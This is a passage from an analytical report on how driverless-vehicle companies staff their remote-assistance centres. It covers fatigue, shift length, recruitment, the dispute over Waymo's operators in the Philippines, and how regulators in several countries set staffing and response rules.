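Older estimates look far worse. Wagstaff and Sigstad Lie (2011), in *Shift and night work and long working hours*, estimated that the risk of an accident is twice as high at around 12 hours of work as at eight. The two findings may be closer than they look, because a doubling by the twelfth hour doesn't double the risk of the whole shift. If the hourly risk stayed level for eight hours and then climbed steadily to twice that level, the average over a 12-hour shift would be only 17 per cent higher than over the first eight hours. The last hours would still be the most dangerous, so a company with 12-hour shifts has good reason to give its most difficult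 requests to people who have just started their shift.

Control-room work is closer to a remote operator's job. For *Effects of Shift Work on Cognitive Performance, Sleep Quality, and Sleepiness* (2016), Kazemi, Haidarimoghadam and colleagues tested 60 control-room operators at an Iranian petrochemical complex before and after 12-hour shifts. The operators worked seven nights and seven days in a row, then had seven days off. In one test they had to press a key when a 4 appeared on the screen and ignore everything else.

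| Measure | Day shift, before and after | Night shift, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key presses out of 150 stimuli | 0.40 and 0.95 | 0.68 and 1.55 |
| Memory test, correct out of 120 | 106 and 102 | 105 and 95 |
| Reaction time | 228 and 255 ms | 228 and 244 ms |
| Sleepiness on a scale of 1 to 9 | 3.1 and 2.1 | 1.7 and 5.1 |

Mistakes more than doubled from the start to the end of both day and night shifts. Day workers felt more alert at the end than at the start, so feeling awake was a poor guide to performance. Kazemi and colleagues blame long hours and recommend shorter ones, but nobody in their study worked an eight-hour shift, so it doesn't show how much better a shorter shift would have been. *Burnout, Sleep, and Sleepiness during Day and Night Shifts* cites relevant American research on control-room operators and gas-utility staff, whose performance on a set of tests declined.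 The researchers attributed the decline to the extra hours of a 12-hour shift.

Long shifts also have advantages. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* lists more days off, greater job satisfaction in some studies, and fewer handovers, which are risky in many jobs. The handover argument is weaker for operators whose requests last seconds, because they seldom have anything to hand over, but it matters more for someone halfway through dealing with a crash.

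The extra days off that come with 12-hour shifts may help people sleep more, though the findings conflict. In *Impact of sleep-wake features on fatigue among female shift work nurses*, which covered 152 nurses, those on 12-hour shifts slept 7.6 hours on average and those on eight-hour shifts 6.1. The 12-hour group also felt less fatigued before work, but reacted more slowly before a night shift (288 against 269 milliseconds). The groups were different people, so something other than the schedule may explain these differences. In *Sleep and well-being before and after a shift schedule change*, intensive-care nurses who wore sensors spent about the same time in bed on either schedule but reported less stress and fatigue on 12-hour shifts. *The Impact of 12‐Hour Versus 8‐Hour Shifts* reports that the share of nurses at another hospital who said they got enough sleep rose from 21 to 89 per cent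 after a change to 12-hour shifts.

On this evidence, Aurora's 12-hour day shift is defensible, although operators may well make more mistakes towards the end. They work 48 hours in their longer weeks, and Matre and colleagues found almost no extra risk at 41 to 48 hours a week. The 12-hour night shift is harder to defend because its last hours coincide with the hours when people are sleepiest.

### Working at night

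The petrochemical operators rated their sleepiness every two hours. At night it stayed low until 11 p.m., when the average was 2.2 out of 9, then rose to 3.4 at 1 a.m. and 5.2 at 5 a.m. A shift that ended at 1 a.m. would have avoided most of the rise. The operators slept 5.8 hours a day when they worked nights and 7.0 hours when they worked days. An Aurora operator who lost sleep at the same rate would be about three and a half hours short by the start of a fourth night.

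Kazemi and colleagues cite earlier estimates that the risk of accidents and errors is 28 per cent higher on night shifts than on day shifts, and that it rises by 36 per cent by the fourth night in a row. Yet people tend to feel sleepiest on their first night, often because they have been awake since that morning. Operators may therefore feel they have adapted while their risk of error is still rising.

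Aurora's night operators work three or four nights in a row, which avoids the longest runs. Interiano did not say whether the same people alternate between days and nights. This matters because Wagstaff and Sigstad Lie found a substantially higher accident risk in shift work that includes nights, but thought permanent night work might offer some protection because the body clock can adjust. Waymo's mention of "dedicated" shifts may mean some of its operators work permanent nights, but the body clock has little chance to adjust if people return to daytime life on their days off.

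Tesla limits operators to five days in a row, which would allow five consecutive night shifts, but it did not say what hours they work. May Mobility's usual shifts end by 6 p.m., so its operators largely avoid night work, but the service can't run late with the same staff.

Some direct evidence from monitoring work comes from Spanish ship-traffic centres, where Crestelo Moreno and colleagues asked 23 operators to rate their fatigue and sleepiness every hour. Fatigue increased with mental workload, particularly at night, and rose less over a shift among operators who usually slept longer. But the night watch lasts ten hours and the day watches seven, so the study can't separate the effect of working at night from that of working longer.

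Workload at a remote operations centre may well be lightest when operators are most tired. In the example fleet, the seven operators on duty after midnight are busy 60 per cent of the time, which leaves plenty of idle time in which they could fall asleep.

### Breaks

Injury records from a few workplaces suggest that injury risk rises with the time since the last break, and is roughly 60 per cent higher after 90 minutes to two hours than in the first half-hour. The estimate is imprecise, and the true increase could be close to zero. May Mobility's operators take a break every 75 minutes. Tesla's operators get three breaks, which divide their 7.5 hours at the desk into stretches averaging 112 minutes, unless they get permission for more breaks.

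Neither interval would prevent the decline that Mackworth measured, which set in after half an hour of continuous watching. This matters less for operators who only answer requests, because their work already has gaps. A company that required continuous monitoring would need to move people to other tasks far more often than under any of these four schedules.

A centre also needs extra staff to cover breaks. To keep 20 people at their desks while everyone takes a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, it needs 23 on shift. If it has only 20, two or three are always away, and the mean wait rises from 6 seconds to 30 or more.

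Aurora requires people to leave their workstation during a break, which prevents a colleague from calling them back for a quick request. It is impossible to judge whether these breaks offset a 12-hour shift without knowing how long they are.

### Keeping tired people off the desk

May Mobility asks operators before every shift whether they are well rested and sober, and a manager assesses whether each is fit to work. Canadian railways use a standard sleepiness scale for the same purpose. These checks can catch someone who arrives exhausted, but they are much weaker before a night shift. The petrochemical operators felt most alert just before they started and sleepiest ten hours later, so asking again at 3 a.m. would be more useful.

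Most of the other controls depend on operators admitting that they are tired. Aurora trains them in managing fatigue, gives them time off for it and bans retaliation against anyone who reports it. May Mobility immediately takes tired operators off live work and doesn't treat this as discipline. Tesla doesn't make people continue if they report symptoms, but it also warns in its letter that "drowsy or fatigued driving" can lead to dismissal. An operator who has already nodded off may therefore choose not to report it.

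Waymo's operators can log out at will without asking a supervisor, but on a small night crew they may still feel pressure from colleagues to stay logged in. If one of the seven overnight operators in the example logs out, the mean wait rises from 3 seconds to 11. If two log out, it rises to 45 seconds, and if three do, the remaining four can't keep up. Waymo can reassign work to other sites, so its operators should find it easier to log out. People will also hesitate to log out if the time away counts against them in appraisals, and McNamara did not say whether it does at Waymo.

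Automatic alarms don't rely on operators to admit they are tired. Tesla's software is meant to detect inattentive operators, but the company has not disclosed what it measures or how often it is wrong. Looking away from the screen is a clear warning sign when an operator is driving a car remotely but may mean nothing when the operator is waiting for a request, so an alarm that works for one job could be a nuisance in the other. The recorded test requests that would reveal approval by habit could also reveal fatigue if the company compared operators' speed and accuracy in the second and eleventh hours of a shift.

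A company with centres in distant time zones can also avoid some night work. The Philippines is 15 hours ahead of Arizona, so Waymo's 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. shift in Arizona runs from noon to 9 p.m. there. Waymo has not said that it uses its overseas staff in this way. Its Event Response Team would still need to work nights, because crashes happen at all hours and the team works only from the United States, where Arizona and Michigan are two or three hours apart.

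## Recruiting, training and locating the staff

An operator can respond to a vehicle's request for guidance from anywhere with a good connection, but six of the seven companies that replied to Senator Markey keep all their operators in the United States. Waymo, the seventh, also uses operators in the Philippines and has had to defend the practice in Congress.

### Who gets the job

All seven companies require a driving licence, although only Tesla lets its operators drive vehicles remotely. Interiano said Aurora requires one so that it can check applicants' driving records and turn away people with serious offences. Some of the judgements operators make, such as whether a van is parked, don't require driving experience. Markey's office found that Motional makes an exception for a few operators who can't get a licence because of a physical disability.

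| Company | Licence | Other requirements or preferences | Alcohol and drug checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US, with five years of driving history | Attention to detail, communication skills | Test at hiring and on suspicion |
| May Mobility | US | Experience of remote operations; prefers a related degree | Questions before every shift |
| Motional | US, with the exception above | Background check | Possible test on signs of impairment |
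| Nuro | US, with a clean record | State permit review for operators in California | Regular tests |
| Tesla | US, held for three years | Prefers ride-hailing or similar experience | Tests at hiring, at random, on suspicion and after accidents |
| Waymo | US or Philippine, with five clean years | Colour vision and spatial tests; good English in the Philippines | Tests at hiring, at random and on suspicion |
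| Zoox | US | Computer and communication skills | Test at hiring |

Waymo gives the colour-blindness and spatial tests to operators at all its sites. An operator has to tell a red light from an amber one and judge from a flat picture whether a path round an obstacle is wide enough. In the Philippines, applicants also need English at level B2, the fourth of six levels on a European scale. That should be enough to answer a written prompt. Calming an injured rider or following a police officer's shouted instructions is harder, and Waymo's American incident team handles those conversations.

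Waymo tests 45 per cent of its operators for drugs and alcohol every three months. If it draws names independently each time, an operator has about a 9 per cent chance of going a year without a test.

Companies disagree about what kind of experience helps. Aurora has retrained some of its own truck drivers, Tesla looks for people who know the local driving laws, and May Mobility prefers graduates in a field related to automated vehicles. None has published a comparison of how these groups perform.

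### Training and certification

Motional's training takes about 60 days. Recruits attend classes, practise on a closed course, and then handle requests while an instructor watches over their shoulder.

May Mobility's recruits start with a multi-day bootcamp and interactive simulations. Assessors use a standard scoring sheet to mark recruits' simulator work and knowledge of procedures. Those who pass help real vehicles under close supervision, first away from public roads and then on them.

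Waymo certifies people separately for each type of request. Recruits attend lectures on the driving system, watch working operators, practise on playbacks of real events and spend supervised time on the live tools. Operators can open only the tools they are certified to use, and they can't change their own access. Separate certification splits the pool of operators, which lengthens waits, but it lets recruits start on simple requests, such as checking whether a car is clean, while they learn the harder ones.

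All Waymo operators must recertify every six months. With the 397 operators estimated earlier, that comes to about 15 people a week. Zoox adds training when it changes its tools or extends the area its cars serve.

Training also limits how fast a fleet can grow. If Waymo reaches its target of 20,000 cars and still has 43 vehicles per operator on duty, it will need about 2,600 operators in total, roughly 2,200 more than in February. On a schedule like Motional's, operators needed in December would have to start training by October. Better software could reduce the number needed, but Waymo has to hire before it knows by how much.

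### The dispute over the Philippines

At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Markey asked Peña, Waymo's safety chief, where the company's operators worked. Peña said some were abroad and, when pressed, named the Philippines, but had no precise figures, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026). Two weeks later, McNamara wrote that about half of Waymo's operators work there. Vendors oversee them under Waymo's direct supervision, and Waymo's managers help check quality.

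Waymo defends its use of Philippine operators mainly by pointing to the limits of their job. They answer questions and suggest paths, while the car makes the driving decisions and only the American team handles crashes. The company also trains the Philippine staff in American road rules. A spokesman told *People* magazine that hiring there was part of an effort to scale up globally, and McNamara wrote that Waymo would keep a mix of local and international staff as it expands around the world.

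Neither man gave cost as a reason, though Markey criticised companies for automating driving jobs while relying on lower-paid workers abroad. The possible saving from employing operators abroad is modest. At the $30 wage assumed earlier, 397 operators would cost about $25 million a year. Even if the half in the Philippines cost nothing, replacing them with Americans would add about $12 million a year, or 60 cents a trip.

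Markey's first objection is that a Philippine licence doesn't show that someone knows American road rules. His office calls the US licence exam a basic safety requirement for anyone who influences a vehicle on American roads. But road rules differ between American states, so an operator who passed the test in Michigan has not been examined on Texas law either. How well Waymo teaches each city's rules matters more, as does how much an operator's own driving experience helps in interpreting American street scenes. Waymo has published no test results on either.

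His second objection is distance, but the longer delay from the Philippines matters little for a request that takes many seconds to handle, as explained in the earlier discussion of latency.

The security objection is more serious. In Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026), Markey warned that overseas centres may be more open to "physical takeover by hostile actors", who could gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles. Waymo's operators have no steering or accelerator controls, so driver-like control seems unlikely, but intruders could send wrong answers that the cars cannot check, or no answers at all. Slow answers alone can block streets, as they did in the San Francisco blackout. Waymo restricts entry to its centres and requires a hardware security key or similar device to log in.

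An attack like that could also happen in Arizona, but if it happened abroad, American investigators would need another government's cooperation to search the building or question the staff. Markey's office also argues that foreign law, rather than American rules on cybersecurity and data protection, may govern work done there.

At the hearing, Peña described these operators' advice as "just one additional input". Koopman replied in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that one additional input can be enough to make someone a driver. He suggested that during the tens of seconds when a Waymo car is asking for help, it might count as Level 2, which requires a human driver to supervise the system constantly. If so, operators in the Philippines would be driving in the United States.

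The comparison with Level 2 is weak because a Level 2 driver can brake at any moment and Waymo's operators can't. Koopman's argument is stronger when the car can't check the operator's answer, as with the school bus in Austin.

California legislators took Waymo's side on this point. An early version of SB 1246, a bill on automated vehicles, would have required remote assistants to work in the United States and hold a Californian licence. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation objected in *SB 1246* (2026) that assistants do none of the driving, and that the licence rule would shut out Americans from other states. In the version that passed, only remote drivers must work in the United States and hold an American licence, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*.

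The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which sponsored the bill, had a different reason for the original rule. It argued that automated vehicles replace American drivers, so the new jobs they create should be in the United States. Evidence about safety can't settle that argument. NDTV's *Waymo Reveals Its Driverless Cars Are "Guided" By Remote Workers In Philippines* quotes Markey making a similar point at the hearing: "It's another thing when the jobs just go completely overseas."

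The dispute crosses party lines. Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, asked the Transportation Department in February to investigate the Philippine operators, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The department said only that it would respond to him.

Bot Auto, a driverless truck company in Houston, has since promised to use only operators in the United States. The Trucker's *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations* quotes Major Omar Villarreal, a Texas public safety official, as saying that miscommunication or a poor connection can cause delays in an emergency. Bot Auto's operators talk to police at the roadside and can help shut a truck down when an officer asks. Waymo also keeps this kind of work in the United States, so Bot Auto's reasons are only a weak argument against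 having staff in the Philippines answer simpler questions.

### Do operators abroad make more mistakes?

Nobody outside Waymo knows which group of staff makes more mistakes. McNamara withheld the company's incident records as confidential, and Waymo has not published error rates for any of its sites. The wrong answer in Austin came from Michigan, but a single case is not enough to compare the groups.

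Motional told Markey that its operators had never contributed to a crash or a near miss. This is only partly reassuring, because its cars typically have a supervisor on board who might step in before an operator's wrong answer causes harm.

Waymo could compare error rates in the two countries fairly easily by giving operators in both the recorded test requests suggested earlier. To distinguish an error rate of 1 per cent from one of 1.5 per cent with reasonable confidence, it would need about 7,700 answers from each group, or about 40 requests per person with 200 operators in each country. Comparing mistakes on live requests would be less fair, because the American operators include the team that takes the hardest cases.

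### Speed and care

Waymo and Motional time their operators and also assess their results. Waymo's team leads check a sample of work for correctness and coach operators every month, and Motional counts how many requests operators complete successfully. At Tesla, senior staff audit randomly chosen cases, and an operator with a knowledge gap stops live work for more coaching. May Mobility's managers watch operators during shifts and search the company's database for sessions that could have gone better. They turn those sessions into training simulations and dismiss operators whose mistakes are severe or persistent.

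Companies have a good reason to want faster operators, because they would need fewer of them. In the example centre, 18 operators who took 54 seconds over each request could keep waits about as short as 20 who took a minute. Each desk takes 5.7 people to staff, so running two fewer desks would mean employing about 11 fewer people.

Wrong answers are harder to spot than slow ones, and checking a sample of work only partly helps. Suppose an operator answers 7,000 requests a month and a team lead checks 50 of them. An operator who gets 1 per cent of answers wrong has a 61 per cent chance of showing no mistakes in the sample, and one who gets 2 per cent wrong still has a 36 per cent chance, so the team lead can't reliably tell them apart.

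In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that if an employer rewards the part of a job that is easy to measure, workers may neglect the part that isn't. Lawrence Brown and colleagues (2005) found an extreme case at an Israeli bank's call centre, where an unusual number of calls lasted only a few seconds because some staff were hanging up on customers to get extra rest. They wrote that this often happens when managers put too much emphasis on short calls. This evidence comes from only one call centre, and an operator who hung up on a car would leave a record, but a "No" given carelessly would be logged the same way as one given carefully.

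Waymo operators who make a mistake immediately lose their certification and have to retrain before they return. This gives them a strong reason to be careful only if they expect someone to notice their mistakes, and it may discourage them from reporting them. Aurora investigates errors partly to find faults in its tools and procedures, and it bans retaliation against people who report safety concerns.

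A company could reduce the pressure by tracking speed for the whole centre and judging individuals on accuracy.

### The TÜV SÜD audit

In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited Waymo's remote assistance programme. According to McNamara, the auditors examined training, cybersecurity and daily operations, and spent several days at one of the centres. They also assessed whether the work was remote assistance rather than remote driving. They concluded that the programme followed the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's 2023 best practice.

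This is better evidence than a company's unsupported word, and McNamara believed Waymo was the first company to have such an audit. But it resolves only part of the dispute. Auditors who check that people follow procedures don't necessarily measure how often those people give wrong answers. McNamara mentioned no measured error rates and no test of what happens when hundreds of cars request help at once. He also didn't say which centre the auditors visited, so it is unclear whether they saw any of the Philippine operators at work. Waymo announced the audit in November 2025, a month before the San Francisco blackout exposed a weakness in its capacity to handle a surge.

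The auditors measured Waymo against the industry's own standard, which Interiano says Aurora "led the charge" to create.

### Contracts, pay and unions

Aurora employs its operators directly and offers them annual bonuses, shares in the company and benefits. Tesla also employs its operators directly. McNamara did not say who employs the American half of Waymo's operators.

None of the companies told Markey what operators earn. The $29 an hour mentioned earlier is a depot worker's wage, and the duties are too different for it to be more than a rough guide. Remote operators have rarely spoken publicly, so nearly everything known about the job comes from employers. Their descriptions of voluntary breaks and supportive coaching may be accurate, but are hard to confirm.

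The companies also gave no turnover figures, although turnover affects both cost and quality. If three in ten of Waymo's estimated 397 operators left each year, it would have to train about 120 replacements. If each trained for 60 days, as at Motional, their training would take as many hours as about 20 full-time employees work in a year. More of the operators on duty would also be beginners.

Unions have so far tried to influence these jobs mainly through legislation, as the SEIU did in California. In Washington, DC, a bill revised in November 2026 would let rideshare drivers organise, along with independent contractors who repair or maintain automated vehicles (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). Rogers explains that federal law generally gives independent contractors no such right. Most private-sector employees in the United States already have it,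 including, in principle, the operators at Aurora and Tesla, but federal law doesn't protect people who work for a vendor in the Philippines.

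## What the law requires of remote staffing

Companies make most staffing decisions themselves, including shift lengths, training and the number of people on duty. Lawmakers have begun to regulate some of these decisions, but they differ on whether a driverless fleet must have remote staff, how many it needs, what qualifications they must have, where they may work and how fast they must respond.

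### The United States has no federal standard

American states license drivers, and NHTSA, the federal regulator, oversees vehicle safety. Someone who advises a car remotely fits neither category well. Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported that no federal standards govern this work, and argued that a vehicle with nobody on board needs much stricter safeguards than one with a backup driver.

Markey published the report on 31 March 2026. The same day, he wrote to Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, to urge an investigation, and said he was working on a bill to set standards for latency, reporting, and operators' location and qualifications (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, press release, 2026).

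That list leaves out the number of staff and the time a vehicle may wait for an answer. A company could meet limits on location, qualifications and latency and still have far too few staff. A latency limit would not have helped the cars that waited for busy operators in the San Francisco blackout. The reporting rules could do more if they required companies to publish their request rates, which all seven companies withheld from Markey.

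The letter does not oblige NHTSA to act. The agency can investigate defects and press companies to recall vehicles. It could therefore act on poor staffing that made vehicles unsafe, but probably only after something had gone wrong. Its November inquiry into Waymo, for example, concerns whether a software fix for school buses was adequate.

The cost of complying with any federal law will depend on its wording. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* describes Waymo's roughly 70 operators as "overseeing" some 3,000 robotaxis, although they answer requests and don't watch the fleet. If a law had required them to watch the vehicles, and each could follow ten, Waymo would have needed 300 people on duty.

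### California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and running driverless vehicles. It adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, after publishing a first draft and two revisions for comment. The California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) called them the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018.

The rules are much stricter for remote drivers than for remote assistants. A remote driver needs an individual permit from the California DMV and must have held a licence for three years, with at most one violation point, no at-fault crash that injured anyone, and no drink-driving conviction in the past 10 years. The company must also describe how it assesses and reduces fatigue. Remote drivers of heavy trucks must follow the same limits on working hours as other truck drivers, which under federal rules generally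 allow 11 hours of driving after 10 hours off.

A remote assistant needs training, certification for each type of request, and a valid driving licence. The text doesn't specify which country must issue the licence, so Waymo's Philippine operators appear to qualify. It also contains no fatigue rule for assistants, so it would allow a 12-hour night shift like Aurora's. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same requirements to commercial fleets.

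The California DMV had planned to require permits for assistants too. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department dropped the plan because assistants do none of the driving, and because permits would burden staff "who may frequently enter or leave a manufacturer's employment". High turnover is also a reason to check staff more closely, since more of them are beginners.

California sets no ratio of vehicles to operators, but a company that uses remote assistance must describe how it assigns requests and how it determines the number of people it needs at a given time. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a marked-up version from January, includes wording from an earlier draft that would have required companies to state the response time and the number and location of staff for cases in which a vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition.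 The adopted text requires them to state only the staff's roles and responsibilities in these cases.

The rules on response time protect police and fire crews, not the vehicles. They took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Companies must keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and answer calls within 30 seconds. Officials must also be able to reach someone within 30 seconds through a voice device at the vehicle. The person who answers must have situation awareness of that vehicle, so a general call-centre agent who takes a message would not be enough.

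California requires remote staff even for cars that never request help, but it sets no limit on how long a car may wait for an answer.

Emergency officials can also send a message that closes an area to driverless cars. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, although the cars may take longer to get out. This requirement partly settles a question left open in March, when Waymo's Sam Cooper would not commit to feeding such notices directly into the company's software.

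Staff must be able to immobilise a vehicle, and either let an official move it or move it as the official directs. Officials may have no way to take over a car without a steering wheel, so the police would depend on the centre. Assistants must also be able to order a vehicle to stop where it is, though the driving system still does the braking. This is more control than Waymo suggests when it describes their work as advice.

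According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can now limit a company's fleet size, area or speed when safety requires it. Companies must report system failures, hard braking and cases in which a vehicle is immobilised. The immobilisation reports could reveal which centres respond too slowly. But the new rules end the reporting of routine disengagements, the data Goodall used to estimate how many operators the country would need. The department's announcement also does not list requests for help among the required reports.

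The rules leave operators' location to the legislature, which dealt with it in SB 1246.

### Germany, Britain and Japan

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in July 2021 to allow Level 4 vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle must have "technical supervision", which the Act defines as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres for it. When the vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it stops safely and proposes a manoeuvre, which this person approves or rejects. The person must also contact the passengers "without undue delay" whenever the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition. A court would judge afterwards whether a delay was excusable, so the company has no fixed response time to plan its staffing around.

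The German Act sets no ratio of staff to vehicles and doesn't require continuous watching, so one person can look after several vehicles. The 2022 ordinance requires these staff to have an engineering degree or a state-certified technician's qualification in a relevant field, plus training by the manufacturer. A company that needed 400 of them would have to recruit engineers or technicians for work that Waymo gives to people with a clean driving record and a few weeks' training. The job consists largely of approving the vehicle's own proposals, so staff may come to approve them by habit, and there is no evidence that an engineering degree makes this less likely.

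A separate German ordinance has allowed remote driving on public roads since 1 December 2025, for a five-year trial period. It treats the person at the remote controls as the driver, who has a driver's duties and can't share attention among several vehicles.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a licence for companies that run vehicles with no "user in charge", meaning nobody on board who could take over. The licensed company, rather than an individual member of its remote staff, has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. The duty to detect problems covers the failure that worried Koopman, in which a vehicle is in difficulty but sends no request for help, so a company could not easily use the lack of a request as an excuse.

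The Act leaves staffing, qualifications and response times to secondary rules. The government was still collecting evidence for them in December 2025 and plans to complete the system in the second half of 2027. Until then, companies can carry passengers under a separate permit scheme for pilot services. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, wanted applicants for an operator's licence to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the service will be safe.

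Japan has allowed driverless services since April 2023. A company needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission and must appoint a supervisor, who either rides in the vehicle or monitors it remotely. A remote supervisor must make sure the monitoring equipment is working and end the automated driving if it fails. After a crash, the supervisor must alert the emergency services and send someone to the scene. The supervisor is not the vehicle's driver and needs training but not a driving licence. In Eiheiji, where the first such service opened in May 2023, one person monitored three slow carts on a former railway line.

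### China's ratios

China has the clearest example of a fixed ratio. In December 2023 its transport ministry issued a trial guide for automated transport services. The guide generally requires a person on board, but lets fully automated taxis use remote safety officers instead in designated areas if the city government agrees. Each officer may cover at most three vehicles.

Pony.ai now reports 20 vehicles per operator, about seven times the guide's limit, and WeRide reports 40, about 13 times the limit. Cities run their own permit schemes, so some have probably accepted looser ratios as companies gained experience. WeRide's ratio rose fourfold in about a year, which fits that explanation. Companies may also count remote assistants separately from the guide's safety officers.

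When China halted new permits after the Wuhan outage, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other agencies also told local governments to tighten their safety reviews, Bloomberg reported. A city could use such a review to demand more operators without any change to the national guide. The draft national standard of June 2026 instead requires the car itself to cope when remote help fails.

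China's data rules also restrict where operators can work. Since 2021, companies have had to store in China any street video that shows faces and number plates, and they need a security assessment before sending it abroad, so an operator in Manila could not easily watch a car in Guangzhou.

| Place | Remote staff required? | Vehicles per person | Qualification | Speed of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
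| US, federal | No | No rule | No rule for assistants | No rule |
| California | Yes, to answer emergency officials | Company explains its method | Licence and certification; permit for remote drivers | 30 seconds for officials, none for vehicles |
| Germany | Yes | No rule | Engineer or certified technician | Without undue delay |
| Britain | Company must detect and respond to problems | Left to secondary rules | Left to secondary rules | Left to secondary rules |
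| China | Yes, if nobody is on board | Three in the national guide; some companies report more | Training | Varies by city |
| Japan | Yes, if nobody is on board | Set through the permit | Training | Immediate action after a crash |

### When the software improves

A regulator that wants enough remote operators on duty can fix a ratio of operators to vehicles, set a maximum response time, or make each company prove that its staffing is adequate. These rules have different effects when the example fleet of 1,000 vehicles needs less help.

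Suppose one regulator requires an operator for every 50 vehicles, and another requires companies to answer 90 per cent of requests within 30 seconds. Better software then halves the request rate twice, from one per vehicle every hour to one every four hours. The first rule still requires the same number of operators for the same fleet. The second can be met with fewer, and companies can calculate how many using the Erlang C formula.

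| Requests per vehicle per hour | Operators under the fixed ratio | Their occupancy | Operators under the response standard | Their occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 83% | 20 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 42% | 11 | 76% |
| 0.25 | 20 | 21% | 7 | 60% |

Under the fixed ratio, the company saves nothing on operators when its cars improve, and the operators spend most of their shift waiting. At China's ratio of three vehicles per operator, the fleet would need 334 operators, who would be busy 5 per cent of the time even at the original request rate. The regulator has to revise the ratio as the software changes, and will usually lag behind.

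A fixed ratio can also be too loose. If requests kept arriving at the original rate but handling time doubled because operators had to keep watching after they answered a request, the 20 operators would fall further behind every hour, and the company would still be obeying the law.

The response standard adjusts by itself, but it can create bad incentives. A company can meet it by making its cars request help less often, which is good if the cars have improved but dangerous if they still need the help. It can also press operators to answer quickly, although wrong answers are more dangerous than slow ones. A regulator also has to specify whether "answer" means accepting a request or resolving it. Participants in the DLR experiment accepted requests within seconds but took much longer to deal with them, so a 30-second limit could be easy or impossible to meet depending on the definition.

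Under a duty to prove adequate staffing, the company would choose its own method and update it as request rates fell. The method could account for factors that neither number captures, such as certification levels and the time assistants spend watching a vehicle after answering its request. But the regulator would need the company's data and people who can check a queueing model. California's rules require companies to report changes to assistants' training within ten business days but set no such deadline for changes to the staffing method, so a company could halve its night shift and leave the description on file unchanged.

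### When a surge arrives

In the earlier example of a power cut, 300 vehicles sent requests for help within seconds, and 20 operators needed 15 minutes to handle them. The 334 operators required by China's ratio would need about a minute. Seven operators, enough to meet the response standard after two rounds of software improvements, would need 43 minutes.

The main weakness of a response standard is that it lets a company cut staff to the level an average day needs, even though the size of a surge depends on how many cars are on the road and what they do when the power fails. Better software may shrink the surge, but the rule does not ensure that it will.

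A monthly average would hide long waits during a power cut. At 250 requests an hour, the fleet sends about 180,000 a month. If all 300 cars in the power cut waited too long, the share answered in time would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points, and the company would still pass. To catch such delays, a standard has to apply to each hour or each call, as California's does for its emergency line.

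A 30-second limit for answering every call is hard to meet. If the emergency line gets six calls an hour and each lasts ten minutes, five people would miss the limit on about one call in 300. If a blackout raised the rate to 30 calls an hour, the same five could not keep up. The company would need reserves who can log on within minutes, which Waymo lacked when a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

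A strict ratio of cars to operators provides plenty of staff for a surge, but they can't help if the cars are unreachable, as may have happened in Wuhan. According to press reports in 2024, Baidu had about three cars per operator, which would have met the national guide.

Proof of adequate staffing covers a surge only if the regulator requires the company to plan for one. The TÜV SÜD audit did not prevent Waymo's backlog in San Francisco. A regulator could name an event, such as a power cut to a third of a city, and require the company to show in a drill that it can cope. In the example, clearing 300 requests in ten minutes takes 30 operators. Seven on duty would be enough if another 23 could log on almost at once, or if the cars needed help less often.

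A fixed ratio makes most sense for a new service, because nobody yet knows how often its cars will need help and the fleet is small enough for the extra staff to be affordable. The regulator can loosen the ratio as the company reports request rates, handling times and wrong answers, roughly as China's cities seem to have done. For an established fleet, a surge drill and a time limit on each emergency call would protect the public better than a ratio. California already has the time limit, and it could add the drill by using its power over fleet size to cap a company's cars at the number its operators can handle in a surge.

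## Lessons from air traffic control

California can now cap a company's fleet when safety requires it. Air traffic control has matched traffic to staffing for decades, and official investigators have examined in detail cases where it failed to. Controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart by watching them on radar or from a tower and giving pilots instructions by radio.

### Sectors and their limits

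Controllers divide the sky into sectors, which are blocks of airspace with sides, a floor and a ceiling. One controller or a small team is responsible for every aircraft in each sector. When an aircraft is about to leave, the next controller has to accept it before the pilot changes to the new radio frequency, so somebody is always responsible for it. Supervisors split a busy sector between two controllers and merge quiet ones at night.

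The US Federal Aviation Administration, which runs air traffic control, sets a limit on the number of aircraft in each sector of airspace. *Monitor Alert Parameter* (2014) based the limit on how long an average aircraft spends in the sector. The limit was five aircraft at once for a sector that takes three minutes to cross and 15 for one that takes nine minutes, and it stopped rising at 18. Local staff could adjust these values by up to three, or further if traffic managers and controllers agreed. The limit triggers a warning that the sector may stop working efficiently, but it does not prevent more aircraft from entering.

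Software forecasts how many aircraft each sector will hold. Staff look 1.5 to 2.5 hours ahead and act about an hour before the forecast peak. In 2014 the system raised an alert for any 15-minute interval in which the forecast exceeded the sector's limit (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014, *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors*).

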